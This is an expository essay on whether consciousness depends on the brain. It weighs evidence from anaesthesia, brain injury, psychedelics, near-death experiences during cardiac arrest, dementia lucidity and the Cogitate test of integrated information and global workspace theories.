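Researchers can roughly measure how complex the brain's activity is under anaesthesia. They send a magnetic pulse into the cortex, the brain's outer layer, record the electrical response, and see how far a computer can compress the recording. Scores range from near 0 for a simple response, which compresses well, to closer to 1 for a complex one. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (Breyton, Fousek and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which 15 volunteers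 received xenon, propofol or ketamine, five on each drug. The volunteers given xenon or propofol remembered no experiences, and their scores fell below 0.31. All five given ketamine reported dreaming, and their scores stayed above 0.31, as when they were awake.

The results are messier when researchers wake people during sedation. In *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures*, Bajwa, Nilsen and colleagues (2025) woke 20 volunteers a total of 52 times from deep propofol sedation. The volunteers described some experience after 24 awakenings, reported none after 5 and gave no usable answer after 23. Brain activity was much less complex than in waking, but its complexity did not differ between awakenings with and without reported experiences. With only five reports of no experience, the study could easily have missed a difference.

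*Dreaming during anaesthesia* (Sikka, Hu and Heifets, 2026) reviewed 157 studies with 87,866 participants. In large clinical trials, typically 3% to 8% of patients recalled dreams, but in experiments the figure was often 40% to 80%. Many patients who remember nothing after surgery may therefore have dreamed and forgotten it. This makes anaesthesia weaker evidence than it seems that drugs can switch experience off, though it is still good evidence that they change it.

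Some patients with severe brain injuries are aware but can't show it. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues asked a woman who seemed to be in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis and then walking around her home. Each request activated the same brain areas as in healthy people. In 2024 Yelena Bodien and colleagues reported that 60 of 241 patients (25%) who did not respond to commands at the bedside followed instructions like these during brain scans or recordings. Failing the test doesn't show that a patient is unaware, since most patients who could visibly obey commands failed it too. But the patients who passed show that people can remain aware after losing the ability to respond outwardly, when enough of the brain still works.

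### Does raw experience begin in the brainstem?

Most researchers look for the basis of consciousness in the cortex. In 2026 the neuroscientists Marshall Devor and Mark Baron argued that it lies in the brainstem, which connects the rest of the brain to the spinal cord. As Starr (2026), in *We May Have Been Looking For The Origin of Consciousness*, explains, one of their main clues is pain. The argument goes roughly as follows:

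1. Stimulating the right parts of the cortex can make people see flashes or hear sounds.
2. Stimulating the cortex almost never causes pain.
3. So the experience of pain probably arises somewhere else.
4. Damage to the brainstem, or tiny doses of anaesthetic there, can abolish consciousness.
5. So raw experience probably arises in the brainstem.

The evidence for step 2 is strong. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* cites a 2012 analysis in which only 60 of 4,160 stimulations in 164 patients caused pain. An earlier statement of the argument, *Might pain be experienced in the brainstem*, adds that the sensations that warn people of an epileptic seizure are rarely painful.

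There is also an older argument for step 5. According to Closer To Truth's *Merker's midbrain-centered reality space*, Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper drew on about 750 operations in which surgeons removed parts of the cortex from patients who were awake. *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* reports their conclusion that patients lost "certain forms of information" but remained conscious, even without half of the cortex. Some children born without most of the cortex also seem to recognise familiar people and show joy.

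But step 3 doesn't follow from step 2, because pain may need several parts of the cortex to act together in a way that a current at one spot rarely reproduces. Step 4 doesn't settle the matter either, because the upper brainstem may be necessary for experience without producing it, just as a television needs to be plugged in but the plug doesn't produce the picture. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* describes the brainstem hypothesis as a minority view and says that researchers more often treat the upper brainstem as an "enabling condition" for experience. As Starr notes, the children's behaviour can't establish what they feel.

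Devor and Baron also use "phenomenal consciousness" in an unusual way. Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness*, reports that they mean the underlying feeling of being present, which remains when someone's eyes and ears are covered, and that they classify particular sights and sounds separately. In the usual sense, phenomenal consciousness also includes seeing movement, which Zihl's patient mostly lost when her cortex was damaged. Locating the source of pain in the brainstem also doesn't make it any clearer why activity there should hurt.

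### Is identity the best explanation?

Many physicalists argue from findings like these that experiences are brain processes. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Experience never changes without some change in the brain.
2. If brain processes constitute experience, this has to be true.
3. Dualists can explain it only by adding basic laws that connect brains to experiences.
4. We should prefer the simpler explanation if both fit the facts.
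5. So brain processes probably constitute experience.

Philosophers call the relation in step 1 supervenience. Nobody can check that it holds for every experience. Bajwa's team, for example, didn't find what distinguished sedated people who were dreaming from those who weren't. But the evidence supports supervenience so consistently that it is reasonable to expect a better measure to reveal a difference between the two groups.

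Chalmers can accept step 1 as a fact about our world. On his view, anaesthesia research provides evidence about psychophysical laws, and brain scans can't show whether he or the physicalists are right. The choice between the two views depends on step 4, and dualists deny that physicalism fits all the facts.

Chalmers agrees that brains cause experiences, so the evidence from neuroscience challenges his view less than the view that consciousness doesn't come from the brain at all.

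### The brain as a filter

In an 1898 lecture on immortality, William James defended the possibility that the brain transmits consciousness from a larger source instead of producing it. He accepted that thought is a function of the brain but pointed out that not every function is a form of production. A kettle produces steam, but a prism only transmits light, though it changes the light's direction and separates its colours. If the brain works like the prism, damage to it would alter a person's experience, just as a crack in a lens alters an image, but the source could survive the brain's death.

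James was right that dependence alone doesn't show production. A filter can also explain a loss like that of Zihl's patient, if one part of the brain normally lets in the experience of movement. Gage's change in personality is harder to explain this way, because a faulty television may lose its sound or colour, but it doesn't turn the hero of a film into a different character. Filter theorists can say that the brain shapes personality too. But damage can also affect memory, language and judgement, and if the brain shapes all of these, it isn't clear what the larger source contributes.

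Kastrup thinks brain activity is what a person's experience looks like from outside, rather than thinking of the brain as an object that consciousness passes through. In *On the Plausibility of Idealism* (2017), he applies this view to drugs and injuries. On his view, an electrode or a dose of propofol is also what something mental looks like from outside, and it disrupts a person's experience much as thoughts can disrupt emotions. He adds that people who seem unconscious under anaesthesia may be having experiences they can't remember, and the dreams in Bajwa's study give this idea some support.

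This account is consistent with the evidence, but we can predict very little from it. The fact that thoughts affect emotions gives no reason to expect that a current in one place will cause a feeling of floating while a current nearby will do nothing. Kastrup has to learn this from neuroscientists, and he would have had no difficulty explaining a different result.

### An example with invented numbers

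Bayes's theorem is a rule for updating confidence in a view when new evidence arrives. It shows why a view gains less support from fitting the evidence afterwards than from predicting it. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose someone starts out assigning a 50% probability to the view that the brain produces experience and 50% to the view that it filters experience. A filter could work in many ways. For example, it might affect only the senses and leave character and memory alone. Suppose this person divides the 50% for filters into 5% for a "detailed filter", which shapes every aspect of experience exactly as a brain that produced experience would, and 45% for all other filters.

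Researchers then find that damage to one small area removes one specific kind of experience. Suppose the chance of this finding is 80% if the brain produces experience, 80% if it is a detailed filter, and 10% if it is any other filter. To update, multiply each starting probability by the chance of the finding on that view:

- Production: 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.400
- Detailed filter: 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.040
- Other filters: 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.045

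These add up to 0.485, and dividing each number by that total gives the new probabilities. The last column repeats the calculation for a second, independent finding of the same kind.

| View | At the start | After one finding | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brain produces experience | 50% | 82% | 90% |
| Detailed filter | 5% | 8% | 9% |
| Other filters | 45% | 9% | 1% |

The detailed filter theory fits the findings as well as the production theory does, so this kind of evidence will never count against it. But it was a tenth as probable as the production theory before the findings, and it still is. People who adopt it after learning about brain damage can't give it the 50% probability they had given to filter theories in general, because most of that probability belonged to versions that don't fit the findings.

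The example makes the production view look slightly stronger than it is. The claim that brains produce experience doesn't by itself predict which part of the brain handles movement, and filter theorists could have learned which part does from the same experiments on monkeys. But the claim does imply that brain damage can impair any part of our mental life, and most versions of the filter view don't imply this. The table also doesn't help us choose between physicalism and Chalmers's dualism, since both belong in the top row.

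### What idealists say about the starting odds

Idealists can object that their view shouldn't start at 5%. Kastrup argues that idealism should start higher than physicalism because it adds no new kind of thing. He compares idealists to people who infer that the Earth continues beyond the horizon, and physicalists to people who infer a second, "shadow" Earth made of something else. If idealism started at 50% and production at 5%, the same findings would leave idealism ten times as probable as production.

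The mathematics can't determine what probability each view should start with, but idealism is not clearly simpler than physicalism. The hard problem is a better reason than simplicity to give physicalism a low starting probability, but it supports dualism and panpsychism as well as idealism.

Kastrup also denies that he has adjusted his view to fit the evidence. If brain activity is how experience appears from outside, he says, the two must correlate. This is a good reply, but appearances can leave a lot out. Kastrup himself uses Hoffman's comparison of perception to desktop icons, which hide what is underneath. If brains are like icons, it is surprising that scientists can learn so much about experience by studying them. So idealism predicts some correlation, but probably not one this detailed.

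### Do psychedelics open the filter?

A filter theorist could make a stronger case by finding evidence that we wouldn't expect if the brain produced consciousness. Psychedelic drugs have seemed the most promising source. After taking mescaline in 1953, Aldous Huxley suggested that the brain is a "reducing valve" that keeps out most of a larger mind, and that the drug partly opens it.

In 2012 Robin Carhart-Harris and colleagues published results that seemed to fit. They injected volunteers with psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, and scanned their brains. Blood flow fell in several regions and rose in none, and people with larger falls in some of these regions reported more intense effects. Kastrup and others have used such results to argue against physicalism:

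1. If the brain produces experience, richer experience requires more brain activity.
2. Psychedelics make experience richer while reducing brain activity.
3. So the brain doesn't produce experience.

Step 2 is doubtful because the scanners measured blood, not the firing of neurons. A 1997 study found that psilocybin increased the brain's use of glucose, and in 2016 Carhart-Harris's own group found that LSD increased blood flow to the visual cortex. In 2013 a team that included Carhart-Harris recorded the brain's magnetic fields and found that psilocybin weakened its rhythms. This can happen when neurons stop firing in step, even if they fire as much as before, just as a football crowd that stops chanting together sounds quieter from outside the stadium even if everyone inside is still talking.

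Joshua Siegel and colleagues found more evidence of this in 2024. They scanned seven adults about 18 times each, before, during and after a high dose of psilocybin, and compared its effects with those of methylphenidate, the stimulant sold as Ritalin. Psilocybin disrupted the usual coordination between brain regions more than three times as much as methylphenidate did, and brain activity became more varied. The people whose brains changed most tended to have the most intense experiences.

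Physicalists also have no reason to accept step 1. During some epileptic seizures, huge numbers of neurons fire together while the person is unconscious. The variety of the activity may matter more than the amount. In 2017 Michael Schartner and colleagues reported that LSD, psilocybin and low doses of ketamine made brain signals more varied than they are during normal waking. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, a 2026 review, describes the same effect for low-dose ketamine.

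Variety can't be the whole explanation either. *Increased signal diversity/complexity of spontaneous EEG, but not evoked EEG responses* found that psychedelic doses of ketamine made ongoing brain activity more varied but didn't make the brain's response to a magnetic pulse more complex. In 2025 George Blackburne and colleagues studied 29 people who had inhaled 5-MeO-DMT, a psychedelic that often removes any sense of self, space or time. The drug strengthened the brain's slow waves, which usually accompany deep sleep, but made them disorganised. Kastrup has objected that a more varied signal may only be noisier, and that noise is a poor explanation of vivid, orderly visions. He has a point, because pure static scores highest on many measures of variety.

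So physicalists don't yet have a good theory of how psychedelics enrich experience. But the argument against physicalism depends on experience growing as brain activity shrinks, and the later studies don't show that. They show large changes in the brain accompanying large changes in experience, as both physicalists and Chalmers would expect. The detailed filter theory fits any evidence that the production theory fits, so these findings don't rule it out, but they don't favor it over production either.

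Anaesthetics are also a problem for the filter view. If quietening the brain lets in more of a larger mind, propofol should expand the mind more than psilocybin does. Kastrup could reply that people forget what they experienced, but Sikka and colleagues found that the dreams people do remember from anaesthesia are mostly pleasant and about everyday life. Filter theorists would have a much stronger case if someone had clear experiences while their brain was inactive, as some survivors of cardiac arrest say they did.

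## Reports of consciousness when the brain is failing

When someone's heart stops, they lose consciousness within seconds. The electrical activity that doctors can record from the scalp then fades until the trace is flat (Koch, 2023, *Do not go gently into that good night*). Yet some survivors remember leaving their bodies, moving through a tunnel towards a bright light and feeling deep peace. The psychiatrist Raymond Moody popularized the name "near-death experience" for this in 1975. In systematic follow-up studies, 10% to 23% of cardiac arrest survivors report one (Martial, Fritz and colleagues, 2025, *A neuroscientific model of near-death experiences*).

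Few people doubt that these survivors had a remarkable experience, but there is disagreement about when it happened. If someone had a clear experience while no relevant part of the brain was active, that would count against every theory in which the brain produces consciousness, including Chalmers's dualism.

Martial and colleagues point out that people have very similar experiences when they faint, narrowly escape a traffic accident or take certain drugs, and that these seem to be as common as the ones that happen near death. Such experiences can therefore occur while the brain is working, so what people remember can't settle whether they also occur when it is inactive. Anyone who thinks they do needs evidence of when the experience happened.

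### AWARE II

Sam Parnia, now at New York University, has led two large studies designed to get this evidence. In the first, AWARE, fifteen hospitals put pictures on high shelves, facing the ceiling, so that only someone looking from above could see them. Researchers recorded 2,060 cardiac arrests. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *AWARE NDE Studies*, 78% happened in rooms with no shelf. Two survivors said they had watched their own resuscitation from above, but neither had been in a room with a picture.

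In AWARE II, staff brought the picture to the patient. During resuscitation they set up a tablet computer that displayed an image, and headphones that played the names of fruits. NYU Langone gives the dates as May 2017 to March 2020. Parnia, Keshavarz Shirazi and colleagues (2023), in *AWAreness during REsuscitation*, report these results from 25 hospitals:

| Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|
| Had a cardiac arrest | 567 |
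| Survived | 53 |
| Completed an interview | 28 |
| Reported memories or perceptions suggesting consciousness | 11 |
| Described a "recalled experience of death" | 6 |
| Identified the image | 0 |
| Identified the sounds | 1 |

Six patients had a near-death experience, which Parnia calls a "recalled experience of death". Three had dreamlike memories, two remembered coming round during resuscitation and two remembered coming round afterwards. Some patients fitted more than one category, so there were fewer than 13 in total.

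Nobody identified the image, but the test was too small for this to mean much. In earlier studies, only about 2% of survivors remembered seeing and hearing events as if from above their bodies. At that rate, 28 interviews would include, on average, about 0.6 people who were in a position to see the picture. Finding ten such people would take about 500 interviews, or about 10,000 cardiac arrests at AWARE II's rates of survival and participation. Health Research Authority's *AWARE II*, the study's official registration, shows that the researchers had planned for 900 to 1,500 cardiac arrests.

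The one patient who identified the sounds doesn't provide strong evidence either. Hedrih (2023), in *The brain can exhibit signs of consciousness long after the heart stops*, gives the words as "apple", "pear" and "banana", which are among the first fruits many people would guess. The patient may also have briefly regained consciousness and heard them normally.

The more surprising results came from electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp. The researchers recorded 85 patients during resuscitation and could interpret the data from 53. Hedrih reports that 47% of the readings showed no activity in the cortex and about 5% looked like seizures. But 22% showed delta waves, 12% theta, 6% alpha and 1% beta, all of which also occur in healthy brains. Some of this activity appeared 35 to 60 minutes into resuscitation, although patients' brain oxygen levels averaged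 43%, below the normal range of 60% to 80%.

Parnia and colleagues think this activity may be a sign of lucid consciousness. But Angeli-Faez, Greyson and van Lommel (2025) point out in *Near-death experience during cardiac arrest and consciousness beyond the brain* that none of the recordings came from a patient who later remembered anything. So nobody knows whether the patients with near-normal brain waves were experiencing anything, or what the brains of the six patients with near-death experiences were doing.

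### Surges in dying brains

In 2013 Jimo Borjigin and colleagues at the University of Michigan stopped the hearts of nine rats while recording from electrodes inside their skulls. Within 30 seconds, before the recordings went flat, fast rhythms called gamma waves became highly coordinated across the brain. Many researchers associate gamma waves with conscious perception, and Borjigin's team suggested that this activity might begin to explain why near-death experiences seem "realer than real".

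The psychiatrist Bruce Greyson and others replied that the rats' brains were not highly active. Their total electrical power was a tiny fraction of what it had been before. Gamma waves made up more than half of what remained, compared with less than 5% in waking rats, but only because the other rhythms had fallen further.

Borjigin's group then analysed brain recordings from four comatose patients who died after doctors withdrew their ventilators (Xu, Mihaylova and colleagues, 2023, *Surge of neurophysiological coupling and connectivity of gamma oscillations*). In two of them, absolute gamma power rose by between 2 and 391 times in the areas measured. Their gamma waves also became more coordinated in a region towards the back of the brain that some researchers consider especially important for consciousness. The other two patients had no gamma surge. Both patients with the surge had a history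 of seizures, though a specialist found no seizure activity in their last 24 hours.

*Enhanced Interplay of Neuronal Coherence and Coupling in the Dying Human Brain* describes an 87-year-old patient with a head injury. After the patient's heart stopped, gamma power fell but made up a larger share of the brain's remaining electrical activity, as it had in the rats.

All five of these patients died, so nobody could ask them what they had experienced. Angeli-Faez and colleagues add that the surges in dying people began before the heart stopped, that forehead muscles can produce similar signals, and that gamma activity can also increase in deep sleep and under the anaesthetic propofol. The recordings are a good reason not to assume that activity in a dying brain only declines, but they don't show that surges cause near-death experiences.

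### Edward Kelly's argument

Edward Kelly, a psychologist and neuroscientist at the University of Virginia, is one of the most determined defenders of the view that near-death experiences are evidence against physicalism. His argument in *Spirituality and Consciousness* (Kelly, 2025) goes roughly as follows:

1. If the brain produces consciousness, nobody should have any experience under deep general anaesthesia or during cardiac arrest.
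2. Some people have vivid, life-changing experiences in these conditions.
3. So the brain does not produce consciousness.

Kelly prefers the filter view. Besides near-death experiences, he cites experiments on extrasensory perception, young children who seem to remember previous lives, and blisters that appear under hypnosis. He argues that together these show that mind and brain are less tightly connected than neuroscientists suppose.

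Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they don't share the same weakness. Much of Kelly's evidence does share one, because it consists of unusual cases that investigators learned about afterwards. The experiments on extrasensory perception don't have this problem, but most scientists don't accept their results.

A physicalist can also reject step 1, because people under anaesthesia still have active brains and sometimes dream. Kelly needs cases in which the experience happened while the brain was inactive. Such cases are hard to establish for three reasons.

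### When did the experience happen?

Angeli-Faez and colleagues make the fullest case that near-death experiences happen during cardiac arrest itself. The brain rhythms most closely tied to waking consciousness disappear an average of 6.5 seconds after the heart stops, and the whole EEG is flat within 10 to 30 seconds. They argue that if the experience began in those first seconds, survivors should remember what was happening around them as it started, but mostly they don't.

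This is a reasonable argument against placing the experience just before the collapse, but it doesn't rule out a time during recovery. Angeli-Faez and colleagues themselves say that after a complicated resuscitation, brain activity may take hours or days to return to normal. A physicalist can suggest that the experience happens during that period, when the brain is active but working badly, and that it may be brief even if it seems long.

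Accurate memories of events during the arrest would be better evidence of when the experience happened. The most famous case is Pam Reynolds, whose surgeons cooled her body to about 16°C, stopped her heart and drained the blood from her brain so that they could remove a swollen artery. Her EEG was flat, and her brainstem did not respond to clicks from speakers in her ears. She later described leaving her body and meeting dead relatives. She also remembered someone saying her veins and arteries were small, and hearing the song "Hotel California". Hospital records and a surgeon confirmed both details.

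But both events happened while her heart was beating, one before the arrest and one after. Angeli-Faez and colleagues accept this but argue that she was probably conscious in between, because she remembered one continuous experience. They also find it odd that she never mentioned the clicks, if she was hearing normally. A physicalist will answer that a memory can seem continuous despite a gap, just as people rarely notice the gaps between their dreams. Patients under anaesthesia sometimes hear, so the two confirmed details don't show that she was conscious when her brain was inactive.

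In another well-known case, a man who was in a coma during resuscitation later described the room and recognised the nurse who had removed his dentures. The nurse confirmed his account. This comes closer to the evidence Kelly needs, because the man's heart had stopped. But nobody recorded his brain activity, and chest compressions send some blood to the brain.

### Does a flat EEG mean an inactive brain?

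The scalp electrodes used in EEG mainly pick up large groups of neurons near the brain's surface that are active together. Martial's team stress in their *Reply to ‘Limitations of neurocentric models for near-death experiences’* (2025) that EEG is poor at detecting activity deep in the brain or in small areas. *Lapses of the Heart* adds that soon after a cardiac arrest, some parts of the brain may have no blood flow while others have a little or even more than usual, so neurons in a few places could still be working.

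Defenders of Kelly's argument can reasonably reply that, according to the leading theories of consciousness, experience depends on widespread communication across the cortex. A few isolated groups of surviving neurons don't seem enough for an experience that people describe as clearer than ordinary life. If physicalists said that any activity at all might be enough, no brain recording could ever count against their view.

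The AWARE II recordings are awkward for supporters of near-death research. If Parnia is right that signs of lucid consciousness can return during resuscitation, near-death experiences might happen at those times, and physicalists would have the brain activity they need to explain them. Angeli-Faez and colleagues disagree with Parnia. They attribute the waves to a malfunctioning cortex and suspect that some came from muscles or chest compressions. If they are right, that would help Kelly's argument, but it would also mean that even specialists can't easily tell from these recordings what a patient's brain is doing.

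### How much can a later memory prove?

Memories of near-death experiences are unusually clear and detailed, and they change little over the years. This supports the claim that people are remembering something they really experienced. But people can't reliably tell when a memory formed, and they often add to their memories without realising it.

Two patients in the first AWARE study said they had seen events from above. One, a 57-year-old man, remembered an automated voice saying "shock the patient". He said that from near the ceiling he saw a heavily built bald man in blue scrubs. Medical records confirmed that staff had used a defibrillator with an automated voice. But the patient could have heard the voice, and he said he recognised the bald man when the man visited him the next day, so his original impression might have been vaguer than the one he later described to researchers.

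Janice Holden reviewed 107 cases in which people reported seeing or hearing their surroundings while unresponsive. She found no errors in 92% of them, but independent sources had confirmed only 34%. People are also more likely to report and publish strikingly accurate descriptions than inaccurate ones, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often such perceptions are accurate.

Memories from this period can be mistaken. In a separate community study, Parnia's team interviewed 126 cardiac arrest survivors, some of whom had misinterpreted their medical treatment. Hedrih gives the example of someone who mistook the sensation of an intravenous line for burning in hell.

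### A physiological model and its critics

Martial and colleagues have tried to explain near-death experiences in physical terms with a model called NEPTUNE. When blood flow to the brain fails, oxygen falls, carbon dioxide builds up and the brain becomes more acidic. Neurons can no longer keep their electrical charge stable, so they fire too easily and release large amounts of chemical messengers. In suffocating rats, one of these messengers, serotonin, rose to 100 to 200 times its normal level.

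Serotonin calms animals when it acts on one type of receptor, and it could cause visions when it acts on another type, which psychedelics such as LSD also stimulate. Disruption where the temporal and parietal lobes meet might produce the feeling of leaving one's body. The researchers suggest that the whole response evolved from playing dead, which helps some animals survive attacks. They also suggest that people who easily feel detached from themselves are more likely to have it.

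The model is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from animals, drug studies and brain stimulation rather than from people having near-death experiences. IFLScience's *Not just hallucinations* quotes the researchers as saying they don't know which combination of these processes would be necessary or sufficient. They also left dualist theories out of their review, partly because they treat the idea that experience arises from the brain as a basic principle of neuroscience. That is a sensible way to build a brain-based model, but the model therefore can't be used as evidence against dualism.

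Greyson and his colleague Marieta Pehlivanova published a critical response, which UVA Health's *New Model Fails to Explain Near-Death Experiences, Scientists Say* summarizes. They argue that hallucinations caused by neurological problems usually involve only one sense and are soon forgotten, whereas people who have been near death often remember seeing, hearing, smelling and touching things. This objection doesn't work well against the comparison with psychedelics, because volunteers who took DMT in a placebo-controlled study had experiences that overlapped substantially with near-death experiences.

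Greyson and Pehlivanova's objection about out-of-body experiences is stronger. They say that electrical stimulation has never given anyone an accurate view of something hidden from their eyes. A feeling of floating is much less than a detailed view of an operating room from the ceiling. But the objection matters only if people near death really have such views, and Martial's team say in their *Reply* that no study has robustly shown this. The team does think some unresponsive patients may still take in information through their ordinary senses.

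### Sudden clarity in severe dementia

Some people with severe dementia, who have not spoken sensibly or recognised their families for months, suddenly do so again for a short time. Researchers call this paradoxical lucidity, or terminal lucidity when it happens shortly before death. In *Is There a Difference Between Terminal Lucidity and Paradoxical Lucidity?*, Peterson, Clapp and colleagues (2022) regard terminal lucidity as a special case of paradoxical lucidity. Koch pointed to these episodes as well as to near-death experiences.

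According to the review *Lucidity*, the literature before 1975 contained fewer than 70 case reports and general statements by doctors and caregivers, and 41 of 49 cases happened in the last week of life. For *Early Descriptions of Family Caregivers' Experiences With Unexpected Lucidity*, Kim, Griffin and colleagues (2021) surveyed 538 people who were caring or had cared for a relative with dementia. Of those who answered the question, 62% said they had seen at least one lucid episode. Most episodes lasted less than half an hour, and only 10% happened within a week of death. The older reports probably made the link with death look stronger than it is, because people are more likely to remember and write down a final conversation.

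*Lucidity in Dementia* (Gilmore-Bykovskyi and Eldadah, 2022) describes the existing evidence as largely anecdotal or retrospective. The US National Institute on Aging has funded six studies to improve it, one of which tests the use of audio and video recordings of patients near the end of life.

*A Multi-Site Prospective Study of Paradoxical Lucidity in Moderate to Severe Dementia* (Tollock, Leontovich and colleagues, 2025) reports what Parnia's group calls the first prospective study, in which caregivers logged episodes as they occurred. It enrolled 151 patients who doctors expected to live less than a year. Caregivers reported lucidity in 93 of them (62%) and described 267 events that fitted reality. In about two-thirds of these events, patients correctly understood what was happening around them, and in about a third, old memories returned. Possible triggers included music, anniversaries,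 emotional distress and changes in medication.

The study enrolled only 11% of eligible patients, and families who had already noticed something unusual may have been more willing to take part. Caregivers also decided what counted as clarity, and relatives may see more in a smile or a familiar phrase than a stranger would. Still, such clarity is probably real and fairly common.

Lucid episodes in people with dementia are much weaker evidence against physicalism than an experience during a flat EEG would be, because these patients' brains are damaged but still active. The episodes suggest that dementia can block access to memories and abilities without destroying them. This surprises neurologists, but if music or a change of medication can restore access, a temporary change in the brain seems the most likely cause. To challenge physicalism, researchers would have to find someone who recovered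 an ability after losing the brain tissue it depends on, with no other part of the brain taking over.

### What would change minds

Planned operations offer a better test than emergencies, because researchers can set up equipment in advance and most patients survive to be interviewed. In some heart and lung surgery, surgeons cool patients to about 20°C and stop their circulation. Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, tested 36 of these patients using the images and fruit names from AWARE II. They interviewed 35, none of whom remembered an image or a word. Three named the correct fruits when asked for the first three that came to mind, which could easily be luck. Three remembered something from around the time of the operation, and one described a conversation with God about whether to go to "the bad place or good place".

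The researchers got usable EEG recordings from only nine patients. During cardiac arrest, six of these recordings were flat and three showed slow waves. None of the three patients with memories was among the nine. The study therefore could not show whether anyone had an experience while their brain was inactive, but a larger study could use the same method to find out.

Physicalists should change their minds if several patients correctly described images that a computer had chosen at random and displayed only while the patients' brains were inactive. Nobody in the operating room could know the images, and the recordings would have to rule out activity deep in the brain as well as near the surface. With ten possible images, one patient would have a 10% chance of guessing correctly, but three patients would have only a one in a thousand chance of all being right. Correct descriptions would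 also show when the experience happened, which memories of a tunnel or a light cannot do. If other hospitals repeated the result, physicalists would have to give up the view that experience depends on brain activity.

Kelly and his colleagues should also be prepared to change their minds. Suppose patients who reported near-death experiences regularly turned out to have had organised brain activity at the time of the experience. Researchers could establish that time by playing different words each minute and asking patients which ones they remembered. Suppose also that many patients said they had looked down on the operating table, but none could describe the image displayed there. Near-death experiences would then be no more of a problem for physicalism than dreams are.

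## Could an experiment tell these views apart?

Hidden-image tests on cardiac arrest patients can't distinguish between physicalism, property dualism and most kinds of panpsychism, because supporters of all three expect the patients to fail to identify the images.

An experiment favours one view over another only if the two lead us to expect different results. Suppose neuroscientists found a pattern of brain activity that always accompanies pain. An identity theorist would say that the pattern is the pain, and Chalmers would say that a law of nature connects them. A Russellian panpsychist would call pain the inner nature of the activity, and Kastrup would call the activity the outward appearance of the pain. The finding would fit all four views, so it would not favour any of them.

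### A contest between two theories

Experiments are better at testing theories about which brain processes go with consciousness. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tested two leading theories against each other in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The team is called the Cogitate consortium, and Chalmers and Koch are co-authors of the paper.

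According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain amplifies it and broadcasts it widely, a process in which the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is central. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how much a network influences itself as a whole, and the theory's supporters expect to find the right kind of network towards the back of the cortex.

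The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds at a time. They tracked blood flow in the brains of 120 participants, recorded the brain's magnetic fields in 102, and took recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of 34 epilepsy patients. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance which results would count against each theory, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

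| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read off what someone sees? | At the back; the front adds nothing | At the front too | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the back clearly showed which way a face pointed |
| What happens while a picture stays in view? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The front responds briefly when the picture appears and again when it vanishes | Some activity at the back lasted; the front responded when pictures appeared but not when they vanished |
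| Which areas work in step? | Areas at the back, for as long as the experience lasts | Front and back, briefly | The planned analysis supported neither theory; a further one found brief links between front and back |

Workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex would respond when a picture appeared and again when it disappeared, but none of the 655 electrodes there showed both responses. This is a serious problem for the theory, because people notice when a picture disappears, and electrodes in visual areas did respond at that moment. For integrated information theory, the worst result was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the cortex. But only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, which should have been one of the synchronized regions, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

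Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. They say each theory has a mathematical or computational core that is hard to test directly, so they tested claims about where in the brain that core is at work. A supporter could revise the claim about location and keep the core. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the same theories in monkeys and mice. Even if one theory wins, physicalists, dualists and idealists could all adopt it.

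### The bet between Koch and Chalmers

The consortium first announced results in New York in June 2023, and Koch and Chalmers used them to settle their bet. According to Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled*, Koch had wagered a case of wine in 1998 that researchers would discover a "clear" neural pattern underlying consciousness by 2023. Chalmers told Snaprud (2018), who was writing for New Scientist, that neither man could remember the exact terms. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) reports that neither theory won outright, and Koch conceded.

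The bet was about correlations between brain activity and experience, so Koch's loss is not a defeat for physicalism, though people sometimes treat it as one. If researchers had found a clear neural pattern, Chalmers could have conceded the bet and remained a dualist, since his theory requires laws that link brain states to experiences. Koch's loss shows that the neuroscience is harder than he expected, but the pattern may still exist, and never finding it wouldn't show that consciousness is non-physical.

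### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed integrated information theory in 2004. He starts from experience and asks what a physical system would have to be like to have it. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, list the six features that the theory attributes to every experience:

- It exists.
- It exists for itself, not for an outside observer.
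- It is specific, which rules out other experiences.
- It is a unified whole.
- It is definite, with exactly the contents it has.
- It has a structure, such as a blue book to the left of a piano.

Tononi and his colleagues then look for physical counterparts of these features. The counterpart of unity is a system whose present state gives more information about its own past and future than its parts do separately. Suppose two switches each copy the other at every step. If the first is on and the second is off, they will swap states at the next step. Anyone who knows the state of both can work out the pair's next state and its previous one. But someone who knows only the first switch's state can't predict what it will do next, because that depends on the second. The pair therefore has information that its parts lack, and according to the theory, it has a small amount of consciousness.

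Φ ("phi") measures this amount. Calculating it involves dividing a system in every possible way and finding how much information is lost. The theory's definition of Φ has changed, and successive versions give the two switches values of 2, 1 and 4.

When systems that could each be conscious overlap, only the most integrated one is conscious. Barrett and colleagues explain that this leads to an unusual kind of panpsychism, in which conscious systems fill space without gaps or overlaps. Most of them have hardly any experience. A neuron in a waking brain has no experience of its own because it belongs to a larger conscious system. This avoids the many overlapping minds that Goff and Roelofs accept, but it has a strange consequence. If surgeons connected two people's brains so closely that the pair became more integrated than either brain, a single new mind would replace both of theirs.

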